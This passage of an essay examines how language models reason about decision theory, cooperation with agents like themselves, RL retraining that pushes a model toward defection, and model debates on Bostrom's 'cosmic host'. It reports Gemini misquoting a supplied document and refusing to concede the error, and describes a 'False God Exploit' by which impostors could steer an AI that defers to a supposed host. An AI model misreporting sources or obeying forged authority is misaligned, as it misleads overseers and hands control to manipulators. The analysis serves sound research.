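No independent group appears to have rerun the 30 scenarios, and developers have since released successors to most of the models tested. Tests on newer models examine the decision theory that the host idea relies on, rather than the host idea itself.

Oesterheld and colleagues found in 2024 that models with more skill in decision theory also favor EDT more, and the pattern has persisted. The correlation between skill on the questions with correct answers and disfavoring CDT is 0.97 among Anthropic's models and about 0.55 among OpenAI's. If the trend reflects better reasoning, it suggests that more capable AI systems will be more open to the kind of cooperation that could sustain a cosmic host.

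Other explanations are at least as likely. Anthropic's newer models are also its more capable ones, so anything that has changed steadily in their training would produce the same correlation. The newer models may have learned more from online forums where most people favor taking one box, or they may predict which answer their developer would like. One tester found that Claude Fable took both boxes when asked plainly, but only one when the prompt told it to ignore the consensus among philosophers. A preference that one instruction can reverse is weak evidence of what a superintelligence would conclude.

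The label "EDT" is also too narrow, because the question set rarely separates EDT from functional decision theory (FDT). *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100 when asked directly which decision theory is correct. *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder* tested models from early 2026 and states its findings in its title. FDT recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem and smoking in the problem where a gene causes both smoking and cancer. A "thirder" is someone who gives a probability of one third that a coin landed heads in a puzzle about a woman who wakes once or twice depending on the toss and can't remember any earlier waking. Thirders typically reason in line with the self-indication assumption, which favours a universe full of observers.

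A model that follows FDT would have reason to cooperate with distant minds that think like it does, but not with those that only behave like it does.

### Whether models cooperate with agents like themselves

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of cooperation more directly. They gave nine models a prisoner's dilemma and told each how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 percent. When similarity wasn't mentioned, every model except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

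When given a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70 percent of its answers at 80 percent similarity, but cooperated less as similarity rose further, and always defected at 100 percent. Each figure is based on ten answers.

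The models' written reasons mostly concerned their own payoff. As the score rose, more answers used arguments like Hofstadter's superrationality, up to 96 percent of them, while few mentioned the welfare of both players. The models that responded to similarity were therefore reasoning much as evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) requires.

The models differed over what a player unlike them would do, and that assumption can determine whether they should cooperate. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a player who did not match the agent's choice did the opposite, and EDT required a 71 percent chance of a match to cooperate. Most of the models assumed that a player who did not copy them would defect. With the same payoffs, cooperating then yields 3 if the other player copies and 0 otherwise, while defecting always yields 1, so a 34 percent chance of being copied is enough to favor cooperating.

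Other results are less encouraging for anyone who wants an AI to cooperate with a host on these grounds. Kundu and colleagues found that Gemini and Claude responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. When models judged similarity themselves from another model's reasoning, they consistently rated it very high. An AI with this habit might judge almost any distant civilisation to be similar to itself and give up resources for agents whose choices have no connection with its own. Cooperation also fell sharply in a game with more than two players, and ECL involves vast numbers of players.

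### How training could undo it

Training, unlike prompting, can change what a model is inclined to do in every conversation. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* describes an August 2026 experiment that used reinforcement learning (RL) to retrain Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model, on prisoner's dilemmas against copies of itself. In RL, a model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns an above-average reward.

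In each round, 16 copies answered the same problem, and each copy's reward was its average payoff against the other 15. Two cooperators each got 1, two defectors each got 0, and a lone defector got 2 while its partner lost 1. If 8 copies cooperate and 8 defect, each cooperator meets 7 cooperators and 8 defectors and averages about −0.07. Each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 defectors and averages about 1.07. Training therefore strengthens whatever reasoning led to defection, even though all 16 would get 1 if they all cooperated.

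Seventy rounds of training in a narrow game made Kimi 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct decision theory when asked in the abstract. On DTBench's attitude questions, 24 answers switched from EDT to CDT and only 2 switched the other way.

The experiment used the simplest set-up likely to produce the effect, and commercial developers are unlikely to train models on exactly this game. But they do train models in settings with several agents, where a weaker version of the same pressure may act over a much longer period. A developer who wanted an AI to keep cooperating with unseen agents could not rely on writing this into a constitution, and would have to check whether later training had made the AI less cooperative.

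### Conversations about the host

*Cosmic Host Moral Parliament* also contains 12 long conversations between models, most of them about Bostrom's paper. In one, the researcher asked one copy of Claude Opus 4.1 to be slightly sympathetic to the host and another to be critical. By about the 24th turn, the sympathetic copy had given in, and both ended up insisting on human oversight and distrusting any outside authority. This may show that the case for a host is weak, or only that Anthropic had trained the model to defend human oversight, in which case it would have given in however good the argument was.

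Opus 4.1 made the sound criticism that deferring to aliens and deferring to simulators need different justifications. Learning that we are simulated would change our picture of reality, and we would have to rethink what our values mean before we could ask whose norms to follow. Gemini 3 Pro warned that an AI trained to expect a cooperative cosmos might advertise itself and offer to trade even if civilisations in fact destroy whatever they can find. It objected that Bostrom was betting humanity's future on the hypothesis that "the universe is a polite society".

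Gemini's most useful contribution was what it called the "False God Exploit". If an AI defers to a cosmic host, anyone who can pass for the host, or for its interpreter, can control the AI. The impostor could be a criminal, a government, another AI or an alien civilisation with no standing among other civilisations. The impostor wouldn't need to threaten the AI, because the AI would already be trying to obey the host.

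Suppose an AI thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that a real host will ever send it a message, and a 1 in 100 chance that somebody will forge one. If a forgery would look just as convincing, any message that arrives is a hundred times more likely to be forged than real. The AI should then ignore it, unless it shows knowledge or power that only a host could have. People would also have much more reason to forge a message to an AI that would give up whole galaxies for a host than to one that would give up a little.

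Ignoring messages does not fully solve the problem. A host that never makes contact can influence an AI only through arguments about what the host probably wants, and people can forge those too by building a plausible case for whatever suits them. An AI can defend itself by accepting only norms it could have derived without help, and by refusing to take drastic action based on any such argument.

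A panel of Gemini 3 Pro, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 then produced a small example of false authority that involved no impostor. The researcher gave all three the 10 percent constitution. Gemini attributed passages to it that implied a 90 percent credence, and the other two corrected it by quoting the actual text. In one run, Gemini never conceded the error and accused them of "hallucinating a more comfortable document". In another, it eventually corrected itself. The fault did not recur in a retry later that month, so it may have been a temporary defect. But if a model can misreport a document it has been given, its account of what an unseen host wants deserves even more suspicion.

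### Testing for discovery

The experiments show how a prompt changes the choices models say they would make in hypothetical situations. They provide very little evidence about whether a superintelligence would discover cosmic norms, because the constitutions told the models that a host might exist and what it might value. The models in the panel without a constitution did not discuss acausal cooperation or cosmic norms. When the three models talked freely under the 90 percent constitution, they discussed cosmic decision theory for about 15 turns, then drifted towards human institutions and how to govern them.

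To test whether models can discover the norms, experimenters would have to leave the norms out and see whether models independently arrive at the same ones. Even then, agreement would prove little, because models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, and researchers have found that they make similar errors and cooperate in similar ways. If ten models condemned contaminating a living moon, they might only be repeating the intuitions of the people who wrote their training data.

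There is also no answer key for questions about a cosmic host's norms. Anthropic has published a Conceptual Reasoning Index for questions whose answers nobody can check in practice. It combines the DTBench questions that have correct answers with two other tests, one of which uses arguments about philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI that experts have rated for quality. A future model that did well on all of these would be worth consulting on what follows from a given description of a host, but its score would not be evidence that the description was true.
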